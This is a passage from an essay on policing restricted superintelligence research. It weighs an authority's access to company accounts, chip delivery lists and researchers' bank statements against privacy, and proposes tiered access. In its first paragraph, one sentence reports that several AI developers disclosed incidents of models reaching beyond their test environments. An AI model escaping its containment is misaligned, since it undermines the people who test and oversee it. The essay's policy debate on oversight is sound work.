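Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction will find it hard to give much weight to protecting a company's cloud discount. They can also argue that much of the intrusion has already happened, since developers show their ledgers to auditors and lenders, and Anthropic published the terms of its main supply contracts in order to sell shares. Outsiders also depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino reports, but a company conducting restricted research would not volunteer that it was doing so.

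The best reply is that a large danger does not make every record useful against it. An inspector who read the bank statements of 5,000 researchers would learn about their debts, illnesses and divorces, and could still miss a $1,750 experiment. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse, and an authority with access to every AI company's accounts might well be one. People who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that a ban would help, would object even to a more limited authority.

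The case for access is much stronger for some records than for others. A chip seller's delivery list contains almost no private information and could reveal an undeclared cluster, so the authority could reasonably see it every month. Reading a researcher's bank statements should require a judge's approval. The authority could also review its demands every two years and stop collecting any record that has never helped to raise or settle a case.
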